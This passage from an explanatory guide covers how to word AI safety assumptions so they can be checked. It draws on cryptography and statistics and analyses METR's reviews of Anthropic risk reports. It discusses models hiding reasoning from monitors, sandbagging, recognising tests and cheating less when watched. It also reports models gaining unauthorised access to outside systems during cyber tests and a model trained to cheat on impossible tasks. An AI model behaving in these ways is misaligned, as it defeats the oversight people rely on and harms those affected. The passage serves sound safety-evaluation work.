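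## Wording an assumption so that someone can check it

A developer can identify the right assumptions and still word them so loosely that nobody can tell when one has failed. The release summary for the model that finds security flaws depends on the assumption that the tests "brought out the most it can do". Suppose another company spends $3 million training the model further, and the model then finds a kind of flaw it had missed in every test. One reader thinks the assumption has failed, while another thinks it covered only what ordinary users could get from the model. They agree about what happened, so more evidence would not settle their disagreement.

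An assumption is *specific* if two informed readers would agree on which observations contradict it. It is *checkable* if a named party, with a stated level of access, can make such an observation before the decision or in time to reverse it.

An assumption first needs specific wording, because people can't look for an observation that contradicts it until they agree on what that observation would be. But a specific assumption can still be impossible to check. For example, nobody can check "The model never wrote about hiding its abilities during training" if the developer deleted the logs.

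A writer can test whether an assumption is specific enough in an hour. The writer gives the same list of ten possible findings to two colleagues who did not draft the assumption, and each separately marks the findings that would contradict it. If their marks differ, a word in the assumption needs defining. For the model that finds security flaws, the developer would probably learn that it had to state how much time and money it expected other people to spend.

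### Who can do the checking

Who can check an assumption in practice matters more than whether it could be checked in principle, because someone with unlimited access and time could check almost any assumption about a model.

| Assumption | The developer | An outside reviewer | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released model scores below 40 per cent on a published test | Can run the test | Can run the test | Can run the test |
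| No reward in training depended on the model's written reasoning | Can inspect its training records | Can inspect what the developer shares | Cannot check |
| Nobody has stolen the model | Can search its security logs, but may miss a skilled thief | Can search the logs if the developer shares them | Would learn of a theft only if someone revealed it |
| The model would behave the same way if it were certain that nobody was watching | Has no reliable test | Has no reliable test | Has no reliable test |

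Even a specialist may be unable to check an assumption without enough access. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that ruling out the possibility that a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The time available to check an assumption depends on the decision it supports. A developer that offers a model through its own service can withdraw it within hours, so it can sometimes rely on an assumption that won't be checked until the first week of use. A developer that lets anyone download the model cannot get it back, so it has to finish checking before the release.

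### Falsifiable assumptions in cryptography

Cryptographers have worked out the strictest version of these tests. Most encryption depends on the assumption that certain calculations would take an attacker too long. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but cryptographers assume that *factoring*, or recovering the primes from their product, is hard. They rely on such assumptions without proof, so they need another way to decide which to accept.

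In 2003 the cryptographer Moni Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, proposed sorting assumptions by how easily someone could expose a false one. He begins with an imaginary conversation in which Alice has designed a new digital signature, a way of proving who sent a message, and Bob asks what assumption its security depends on. Alice answers, in effect, that nobody who has seen many signed messages can forge a new one. Bob wonders whether this is any different from assuming that the signature is secure. An AI developer that assumes its safeguards "work as intended" has the same problem, because that assumption is hard to distinguish from the safety claim it is meant to support.

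Naor states an assumption with three numbers: the size of the problem, the attacker's time limit, and their highest chance of success. "Factoring is hard" becomes "no program that runs for time *t* can factor a random product of two *n*-bit primes with probability above *ε*", which is precise enough that two cryptographers would agree on what contradicts it.

People can then test the assumption with a kind of game:

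1. The designer of the system publishes a challenge, generated at random by a fixed method. For factoring, the simplest challenge is one large product.
2. Anyone who thinks the assumption is false can try to solve the challenge. Naor calls this player the *falsifier*.
3. A *verifier* checks the answer, in this case by multiplying the two numbers and confirming that both are prime.

The game is informative only if two conditions hold. First, if the assumption is false, some falsifier must be able to solve the challenge almost every time, without vastly more work than breaking the assumption would take. Second, if a falsifier can reliably solve such challenges, the assumption must be false.

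Asking people to factor a single number is a poor test of the assumption. Suppose the assumption is that attackers can factor at most one in a million products, but two in a million are actually easy to factor. The assumption is false, yet a randomly chosen product would almost certainly be too hard for anyone to factor. Naor instead lets the falsifier factor any one number from a huge set. Three million random products would almost certainly include an easy one, and the designer can define the set with a short formula instead of listing every number.

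Not every assumption allows such a convenient challenge, so Naor sorts them into classes:

| Class | What it takes to expose a false assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | A short challenge and a quick check, even if attacks rarely succeed | Factoring is hard |
| Falsifiable | A challenge that may get much longer, or slower to check, the more rarely attacks succeed | Nobody can reverse RSA, a common encryption method, without the key |
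| Somewhat falsifiable | The verifier may have to run the falsifier's whole program | A fast cipher such as AES is secure |
| None of these | No known procedure | Any program that produces certain pairs of numbers must "know" the secret number that links them |

Someone trying to refute the assumption in the bottom row would have to produce a program that outputs the pairs and show that no method could extract the secret number from it. Assumptions about a model's intentions are similarly hard to refute, because someone who catches the model doing something suspicious still has to rule out every innocent explanation.

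Later cryptographers broadened the definition. Gentry and Wichs (2010), in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions*, call an assumption falsifiable if it can be stated as a game between an attacker and an efficient referee who can tell whether the attacker has won. The attacker may question the referee during the game, which Naor's one-off challenges do not allow. This definition covers nearly all the assumptions in common use. But Gentry and Wichs also proved that a standard proof method cannot show certain very short proofs to be secure based on any falsifiable assumption, so a designer who wants those proofs may have to accept an assumption that nobody can test this way. Cryptographers are still working out where this limit applies, and *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) examines some related cases.

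### What AI developers can borrow

AI developers can state how much time and money they assume an attacker has and what success rate would disprove their claim, then let other people attempt the attack. They should also let testers search for weaknesses, because a model that misbehaves in one conversation in a million will almost certainly behave well in a hundred random ones.

Stating a budget also protects the developer. Naor points out that someone with far more computing power than the designer assumed could solve a challenge by brute force without contradicting the assumption. Similarly, the company that spent $3 million would not have contradicted an assumption about attackers with $100,000.

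The link between the challenge and the assumption is much harder to reproduce in AI safety. Forging a signature is the very thing a signature scheme should prevent, whereas a laboratory troubleshooting test is only a proxy for making a weapon. Developers cannot instead invite the public to try making the weapon. A model may also detect that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when the challenge is to factor a number.

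Many assumptions about AI concern events inside a company, so outsiders have nothing to test. Naor saw a similar gap in cryptography and listed formulating falsifiable assumptions about physical devices and human users as an open problem.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

Outsiders who cannot set a challenge can still ask the developer precise questions. METR did this in 2025 when it reviewed a risk report on Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic had released that May. Anthropic (2025) argued that the model's *sabotage risk*, the risk of it acting against its developer's wishes in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, was "very low, but not completely negligible". The report was a trial run, and Anthropic's scaling commitment did not yet require such reports.

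In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, lead author Samuel Bowman (2025) explained that his team had expected to make three large, independent arguments: that the model was too weak to commit sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that staff would catch it if it tried. None of these quite worked alone, so the team defended a few dozen smaller claims instead. Most of the later work was asking people what would happen in particular situations, such as who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond. This took conversations with hundreds of people, but a claim about who receives an alert is far easier to check than one that staff would catch sabotage.

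METR saw an unredacted draft in August and commented on several versions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk was very low. They had raised 23 issues with an earlier draft, six of them significant. The final review lists 12 issues, three of them significant, and they thought none would overturn the conclusion.

Several of METR's criticisms were about wording. One of Anthropic's three main claims was that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning during "complex tasks". Anthropic gave examples of such tasks, including sabotaging an experiment without leaving clear evidence, but did not define "complex". METR suggested that Anthropic state the length of task the model could not complete while covering its tracks.

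METR classed the missing definition of "complex" as a minor issue, but the word also contributed to a significant one. Anthropic had used the claim to argue that Opus 4 was not spotting tests and behaving well only during them. METR thought that recognising a test might be simple for the model and might not require written reasoning, in which case a claim about complex tasks did not cover it. If Anthropic had written "tasks that take a person more than an hour", it would have had to explain why the claim also applied to something as quick as recognising a test.

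METR also wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, "such that the conclusion would change if this evidence came out different". Anthropic had given three reasons for thinking Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning: it resembled earlier models, was unreliable at long tasks, and had done badly in tests of sabotage skills. Readers could not tell whether the claim would still hold if one of these reasons turned out to be wrong.

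A table at the end of Anthropic's report comes closer to what METR wanted. It lists the claims that the conclusion depends on, each with an example of what would call it into question for a newer model. The claim that progress is gradual would be in doubt if a new model had at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the last model covered. The claim about monitoring would be in doubt if fewer than 25 technical staff had "any meaningful visibility" into what a new model was doing. The fivefold threshold is specific, but the figure of 25 depends on what counts as meaningful, and only Anthropic has the data to check either. Still, the conditions led Anthropic to decide that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

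### The assurance checklist

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist* of ten assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5, and reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR said that METR removed the specific wording of that checklist from its public report. METR did publish its questions to Anthropic, so readers can judge how specific and checkable they are. In the examples below, "CoT" stands for *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

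| Assumption | Specific? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| The model "did not receive negative reward signals directly on its CoT" for reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour | Yes. One such signal would contradict it | By Anthropic, from its training records. By METR, only if Anthropic shares them |
| METR has "access to raw (not summarized) reasoning traces" | Yes. One summarised trace would contradict it | By Anthropic. METR can read the traces but may not be able to tell whether anything is missing |
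| The model "has not been observed to sandbag / play dumb" during training | Partly. People may disagree about whether a poor result was deliberate | By Anthropic, if it looked |
| "There are no known reasons" to think that test results are "particularly misleading" | No. It leaves open who has to know, and how misleading is too misleading | Barely. Someone would have to find an employee who knew of a reason |

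METR worded four of the ten assumptions in terms of what is "known", although it added precise conditions to one of them. A developer that had never looked for a problem could truthfully confirm the other three.

These broad questions are still useful, because METR could not list every way test results might mislead, and a catch-all question makes it harder for a developer to stay silent about a problem it has found. If the developer denied knowing of any problem, an internal email could later show that the denial was false. But the answer is mainly evidence about what the company knows rather than about the model.

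The assumption about "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming, is better because METR added that somebody must have run monitoring that could be expected to detect it, which makes a lack of reports informative.

### An answer that changed

After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may keep the intentions but learn not to write them down, and anyone who monitors its reasoning will overestimate how much it reveals.

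Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised the report to acknowledge that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and it blamed "internal miscommunications" that METR's questions had brought to light. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in their announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, that the exercise had supported changes to how the company trains its models.

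The conclusion stayed the same. METR thought the training pressure made it more plausible that Opus 4 could hide bad intentions, but still unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

"Negligible" is vague, since one engineer might apply it to 1 per cent of training and another might not. But METR had asked about something that Anthropic's staff could investigate. If Anthropic had only assured METR that the model's reasoning was trustworthy, it would not have been obvious what to check.

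The public cannot repeat METR's check because METR was unable to publish Anthropic's answers. To try to verify them, METR asked Anthropic to show the answers to its employees, so that anyone who knew of an error could object, and sought interviews with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic appealed for volunteers, and METR could also approach other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account did not substantially contradict the answers. A review like this is more likely to catch an honest mistake than a lie. METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's other information, including its estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had grown between models.

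Anthropic made a similar mistake again. It disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The 2026 post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system receives could have caught the error. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random samples miss them all is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000.

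That inspection would probably have missed a separate error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, because a hundred samples would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including a faulty one. The post also describes an automatic test for large numbers of episodes, which changes the chain of thought, keeps everything else the same and compares the rewards. The same test can help check one commenter's argument that exposing the model's reasoning would have had no effect, because the reward in the affected tasks depended only on whether the model finished the job. If the commenter is right, changing the reasoning would not change the reward.

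### Three assumptions rewritten

The rewritten versions below are invented, as are their figures. They start from the kinds of wording that METR and Anthropic used.

*"The model cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks."*

> In software tasks that take a skilled engineer between 30 minutes and 8 hours, the model can complete a hidden second task undetected by our monitor in at most 5 per cent of attempts. This limit holds for any team that spends up to four weeks and $100,000 on prompting or further training. The outside team named in the appendix will make 400 attempts before release. If more than 30 succeed, the assumption is false.

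If the true rate were 5 per cent, the team would expect 20 successes, and luck alone would produce more than 30 in only about one in a hundred such trials. The new wording covers only tasks that take at least 30 minutes, so the developer can no longer use it to argue that the model would fail to recognise a test, and would need a separate assumption for that.

*"Training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning."*

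> Our reward system never received the model's chain of thought. Before release, an engineer who did not build the training tasks will inspect 100 samples of the reward system's input from each type of task. The engineer will also change the chain of thought in 100,000 other episodes and compare the rewards before and after. The outside reviewer will choose all samples at random. This assumption is false if any input contains the chain of thought, or if changing the chain of thought alters a reward by more than the normal variation between runs.

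If one episode in 10,000 were faulty, the larger sample would contain about ten faulty episodes. Letting the reviewer choose the samples prevents the developer from selecting clean ones. The public still has to trust the reviewer, but the reviewer could publish the number of faults without revealing how the training works.

*"There are no known reasons to think that the test results are misleading."*

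> On 1 March we asked all 40 people who trained or tested the model whether they knew of any reason its scores might understate its abilities. The appendix lists the six reasons they gave and what we did about each. Before release, the outside reviewer will privately interview ten of the 40, chosen at random. This statement is false if any of the 40 knew of another reason on that date.

This is still a statement about what the staff knew, so the developer needs separate evidence that the tests were accurate. But a reviewer now has a realistic chance of showing that the statement is false. If four of the 40 knew of a reason not on the list, ten random interviews would include at least one of them about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a single interview.

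## Asking whether the evidence could have come out otherwise

Even a specific, checkable assumption has almost no support when the evidence for it would look much the same if it were false. Suppose a developer assumes that its coding model leaves a serious security flaw in fewer than 1 per cent of the programs it writes. As evidence, it accurately reports that no customer has found such a flaw in six months. But few customers inspect the code closely enough to find one, so they might have reported nothing even if the true figure were 10 per cent.

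### What a clean result is worth

To judge a piece of evidence, a reader needs to compare how probable it would be if the assumption were true with how probable it would be if the assumption were false. Statisticians call the ratio of these probabilities the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | assumption true) ÷ P(evidence | assumption false)

If the likelihood ratio is 1, the evidence should not change anyone's mind. Otherwise, readers can update their belief by expressing it as odds and multiplying by the ratio. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of an assumption gives it odds of 9 to 1. If a test then finds nothing wrong, and that result has a ratio of 4.75, the odds become 42.75 to 1, or about 97.7 per cent.

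The table compares that test with a much weaker one. Both nearly always give a clean result when the assumption is true, and in each case the reader starts out 90 per cent sure that it is.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no sign of a problem if the assumption is true | 95 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Chance of no sign of a problem if it is false | 90 per cent | 20 per cent |
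| Likelihood ratio of a clean result | 1.06 | 4.75 |
| Belief after a clean result | 90.5 per cent | 97.7 per cent |
| Belief after a sign of a problem | 82 per cent | 36 per cent |

A developer could report a clean result on either test as "we found no sign of a problem". A clean result on the weak test raises the reader's belief in the assumption by only half a percentage point. A bad result on that test would still have left the reader fairly confident, whereas a bad result on the strong test would have made the assumption more likely false than true.

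The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a *severe test*, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. This standard does not depend on how confident anyone was in the claim beforehand. That makes it useful for safety claims, because a developer and a sceptic may never agree on how likely a system is to be safe, but they can still agree that a test would miss 90 per cent of problems.

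Developers sometimes try to make up for weak tests by running many of them. It would take 29 clean results from the weak test to match one from the strong test, and only if the results were independent. They would not be independent if the model could recognise a test.

### How many clean trials a developer needs

Many assumptions set a limit on how often something goes wrong. A model that fails in 1 per cent of trials has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent trials in a row. A developer therefore needs roughly 300 such trials without a failure to support, with 95 per cent confidence, an assumption that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

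For other low failure rates, the number of clean trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. A developer needs about 3,000 to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. Ten clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

These numbers hold only if the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, they need about 600 trials instead of 300. The trials also have to differ from one another, because 300 rewordings of one request may all succeed or fail together. And if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, more trials will only give a more precise measure of its behaviour in tests.

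### Anthropic's staff survey

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating scientific research was "very low", but this claim rested on a weak test. One worry behind this part of the report is that a model able to do AI research could speed up AI progress faster than anyone can manage. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

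By then, Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer show that it lacked the necessary abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

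Sixteen people who each saw a 45 per cent chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who saw no chance. METR objected that the true risk could be anywhere between 0 and 50 per cent, which is far too wide to support "very low". The sample was also small. If one in six of the company's researchers had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about 5 per cent of the time.

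Five of the 16 participants first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic would not have contacted anyone who chose "unlikely" because they misread the question, so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR considered this a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

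The survey's wording may also have influenced the staff's answers. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher level of risk, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR, which had run trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, also doubted that people judge such effects accurately.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because it asked only whether the model could replace a researcher. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

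METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. The lack of reports is a stronger test than the survey, because somebody would probably have noticed if a widely used model could automate a scientific field. But this evidence came only after the release, so Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model.

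The review led to one correction. Anthropic told METR that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, so the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR published both its original review, which lists this as a significant issue, and an updated version, which omits the issue because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR's overall verdict was the same in both. It recommended that future surveys use more participants, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1 per cent".

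Anthropic had a more informative test by August. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a benchmark called CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose the causes of problems the company has already solved internally. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85 per cent could fully substitute for its research staff. Its best model scored 62.8 per cent. Outsiders can dispute the 85 per cent threshold, but a score of 90 would have counted against Anthropic's claim. It is hard to say which survey result would have done so.

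### The misalignment argument of August 2026

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a more ambitious argument about the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will deliberately tamper with them in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable internal model, as they stood on 15 July.

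Anthropic divided the risk into three kinds of misalignment: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is *pervasive* (affecting the model's behaviour across many situations), and unknown misalignment that is *context-dependent* (appearing only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss). The expected harm from each kind is the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm the company would fail to prevent.

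Claim 1 is that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to assess and restrain them. This claim does not itself set a limit on any of the three kinds of risk, but the claims that set those limits depend on it.

| Anthropic's claim | Why it depends on Claim 1 |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The bad behaviour that people have seen might be only the part that a model failed to hide |
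| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Anthropic would have seen signs of it only if models cannot hide them |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The same, and the signs would be rarer |
| 5. Anthropic is likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Its safeguards can stop only what somebody or something detects |
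| 6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same, for a problem that has already escaped detection |

The remaining two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a model could cause a catastrophe (Claim 7) and that there is little risk of someone making a model misaligned on purpose (Claim 8).

Anthropic placed Claim 1 first and acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. This makes it easy to see that Claim 1 is a key assumption.

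### When no evidence counts as evidence

Claim 1 lets Anthropic treat the absence of warning signs as evidence that nothing is wrong. This inference is reasonable if warning signs would have appeared had something been wrong. Its strength depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to hide them.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure that a model has no severe misalignment. A well-behaved model passes every check 95 per cent of the time, and so does a misaligned model that can hide its misalignment. A misaligned model that cannot hide it passes every check 5 per cent of the time.

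| Chance that a misaligned model could hide it | Chance that a misaligned model passes | Belief that the model is well behaved after it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 5 per cent | 99.4 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 14 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 94.5 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 95 per cent | 90 per cent |

In the bottom row, the reader has learned nothing from the checks. The reader's remaining doubt is more than three times as large in the 50 per cent row as in the 10 per cent row, although the model passed the same checks in both.

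A clean result also makes any remaining misalignment more likely to be the kind that can hide. In the 10 per cent row, most misaligned models that could not hide would have failed the checks, so about 68 per cent of the misaligned models that pass can hide. Anthropic's safeguards would therefore have to work against misaligned models that are, on average, better at hiding than the original 10 per cent suggests. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Claim 6 without the arithmetic, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, it has already escaped detection, so the company is unlikely to have prevented the harm.

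Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that models did badly in tests of reasoning without writing it down and of disguising their actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise these tests and do badly on purpose. A low score could therefore come from a model with either weak or strong covert capabilities.

A developer can make low scores more informative by training a copy of the model on similar tasks and rewarding it for doing well. If the copy still does badly, the model is more likely to lack the ability, because training would probably have brought out an ability it was holding back. A researcher who helped write the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 suggested this approach for dangerous capabilities in general.

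### Whether the search would have found anything

A clean record also depends on how thoroughly people have looked. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic identified a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

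Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed the first three incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, and asks how it can be sure it would notice something worse. His question matters for Claim 3, which relies partly on the company's experience with earlier models. The January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so for about seven months Anthropic thought its experience with that model had been better than it was.

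Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents again, but no others as severe. Finding the known incidents shows that the search could detect what it was looking for. Four is a small sample, though, since a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in sixteen. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search had flagged, so the result also depends on Claude reporting what it finds.

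On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report later in August, so it judged known misalignment before examining one of the most serious known examples. It published its review in October.

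Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training would explain the improvement, but so would a greater ability to recognise tests. More well-behaved runs of the same exercise could not show which explanation is right, because both predict them. A more useful experiment would compare how the newer models behave when they believe a situation is real and when they believe it is a test.

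### The stated limitations and the move to "low"

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, might be more common than Anthropic believes. Some context-dependent misalignment might also be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

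These caveats are much more useful than a remark that no test is perfect, because each applies to a specific step in the argument. Stronger covert capabilities or more evaluation awareness would make a misaligned model more likely to pass, which corresponds to moving down the table above. Sudden changes as models get larger would weaken Claim 3's inference from earlier models. But to judge how much the caveats matter, readers would need to know how large an error it would take to change Anthropic's conclusion. Mowshowitz complains that the company concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

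Anthropic did raise its overall rating for this risk, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company also raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk after finding a gap in its safeguards.

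The new rating shows that events can change Anthropic's assessment. But Mowshowitz, who is inclined to call the risk "medium", doesn't think "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, so nobody can say in advance what would justify the next increase. He also points out that "very low" was hard to reconcile with Claim 8. If the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, the total risk cannot be lower than that.

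### What the reviewers could have found

METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the outcome in a heading as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

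Reviewers who see only the developer's account can find faults in its reasoning, but they would struggle to find an incident the developer missed or left out. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the reasoning is sound, but much weaker evidence about how the models behave.

In November METR completed a review of the August report's section on automated research. It had far greater access this time, including extensive non-public data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which the company had redefined since February. Someone who read only the public report would have been much less likely to reach that conclusion.

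Mowshowitz had no special access, and he treated the quality of the argument as evidence. He assumed that Anthropic had presented the best case it could. He had expected a stronger one, so his confidence that the risk was low fell modestly. This inference is weaker if Anthropic left out its best evidence for security reasons.

Mowshowitz also rejected Claim 7. Anthropic had listed eight ways that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explained how it had dealt with each. He thought this would reassure him only if the company had prepared its defences without those eight in mind. A real failure may well come from something not on the list.

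### Would a deceptive model's system card look any different?

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked Anthropic whether a company that released a deceptive model, wrongly believing it had checked the model thoroughly, would publish a system card any different from the one for Claude 4.

Nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was deceptive, but said that very little of that confidence came from the system card. One reason was that Anthropic ran its tests on many versions of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the final version will pass whether it is well behaved, has learned how to act in those particular tests, or can recognise tests in general.

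Some of the researchers who wrote the card replied that they had not trained the model hard against the assessment, and that they gave more weight to tests whose results they had not already used in training. One admitted sharing the worry and doubted that their methods fully dealt with it. The researchers had not meant the assessment as a safety case. They thought Opus 4 was not faking good behaviour, because it lacked the ability to do so consistently. Claim 1 of the August 2026 report makes a similar argument about much more capable models.

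They also argued that a deceptive model would probably have revealed its deception at some stage. They had examined early versions of Opus 4 and similar older models, and a model still learning to deceive should have made mistakes. This strengthens the evidence, because a deceptive model would have had to pass at every stage of its development. But it assumes that the ability to deceive develops gradually. If abilities can change suddenly, a possibility Anthropic now lists among its limitations, a model might go from being unable to deceive to being good at it between two checks.

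### Models deliberately given flaws

A developer can answer nostalgebraist's question more directly by deliberately making flawed models and checking whether its tests detect them. The developer can then estimate how often a flawed model passes, a figure missing from most reports of a clean result.

Suppose a developer trains 20 copies of a model to have a hidden flaw and leaves 20 copies alone. A team examines all 40 without knowing which are which, and flags 16 of the flawed copies and one of the others. The estimated chance of passing is therefore 20 per cent for a flawed copy and 95 per cent for an unflawed one, as in the strong test at the start of this section. With only 20 flawed copies, the true chance that a flawed copy passes could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. A reader who was 90 per cent sure that a model didn't have the flaw should therefore be between about 95 and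 99 per cent sure after it passes.

Mowshowitz describes an experiment of this kind that Anthropic has begun. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any available means, including cheating. They then gave the altered model programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and it cheated more often than the original. When the researchers described the exercise as a test for cheating, the altered model cheated significantly less and often wrote in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The same description made little difference to the original model.

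The comparison helps identify which tests are worth running. The flawed model looks more like the original when it is told that it is in a test for cheating, so a clean result under those conditions is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic would not have learned this by testing only the original model. The flawed model also seemed fairly well behaved in situations with no score or grader, so clean results there would provide little evidence about this flaw.

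These experiments are useful only to the extent that planted flaws resemble those that develop naturally. Anthropic uses its experience with deliberately misaligned models to support Claim 3, partly because their bad behaviour was unsubtle and therefore easy to detect. A team that finds every obvious flaw may still miss a subtle one. The developer should plant several kinds of flaw, including some the testers have not seen before, and report the results for each kind separately.

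### Predictions registered in advance

A developer can also write down which results would make it give up the assumption before it has any, then give that prediction to someone outside the company. This makes a bad result harder to explain away, though it doesn't make a weak test stronger.

Suppose Anthropic had announced before its February survey that it would count people's first answers, and would not claim a very low risk if more than two of the 16 answered anything other than "unlikely". Five people gave other answers, so under that rule Anthropic could not have made the claim. If it had then discovered that those five had misunderstood the question, it could have reworded the question and asked all 16 again.

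Mowshowitz asked for something similar when Anthropic wrote that it could deal with one of its eight dangers, and would invest the resources to do so, if that became necessary. He wanted the company to specify when it would become necessary and what the company would then have to do.

A registered prediction for the experiment with 40 copies might read:

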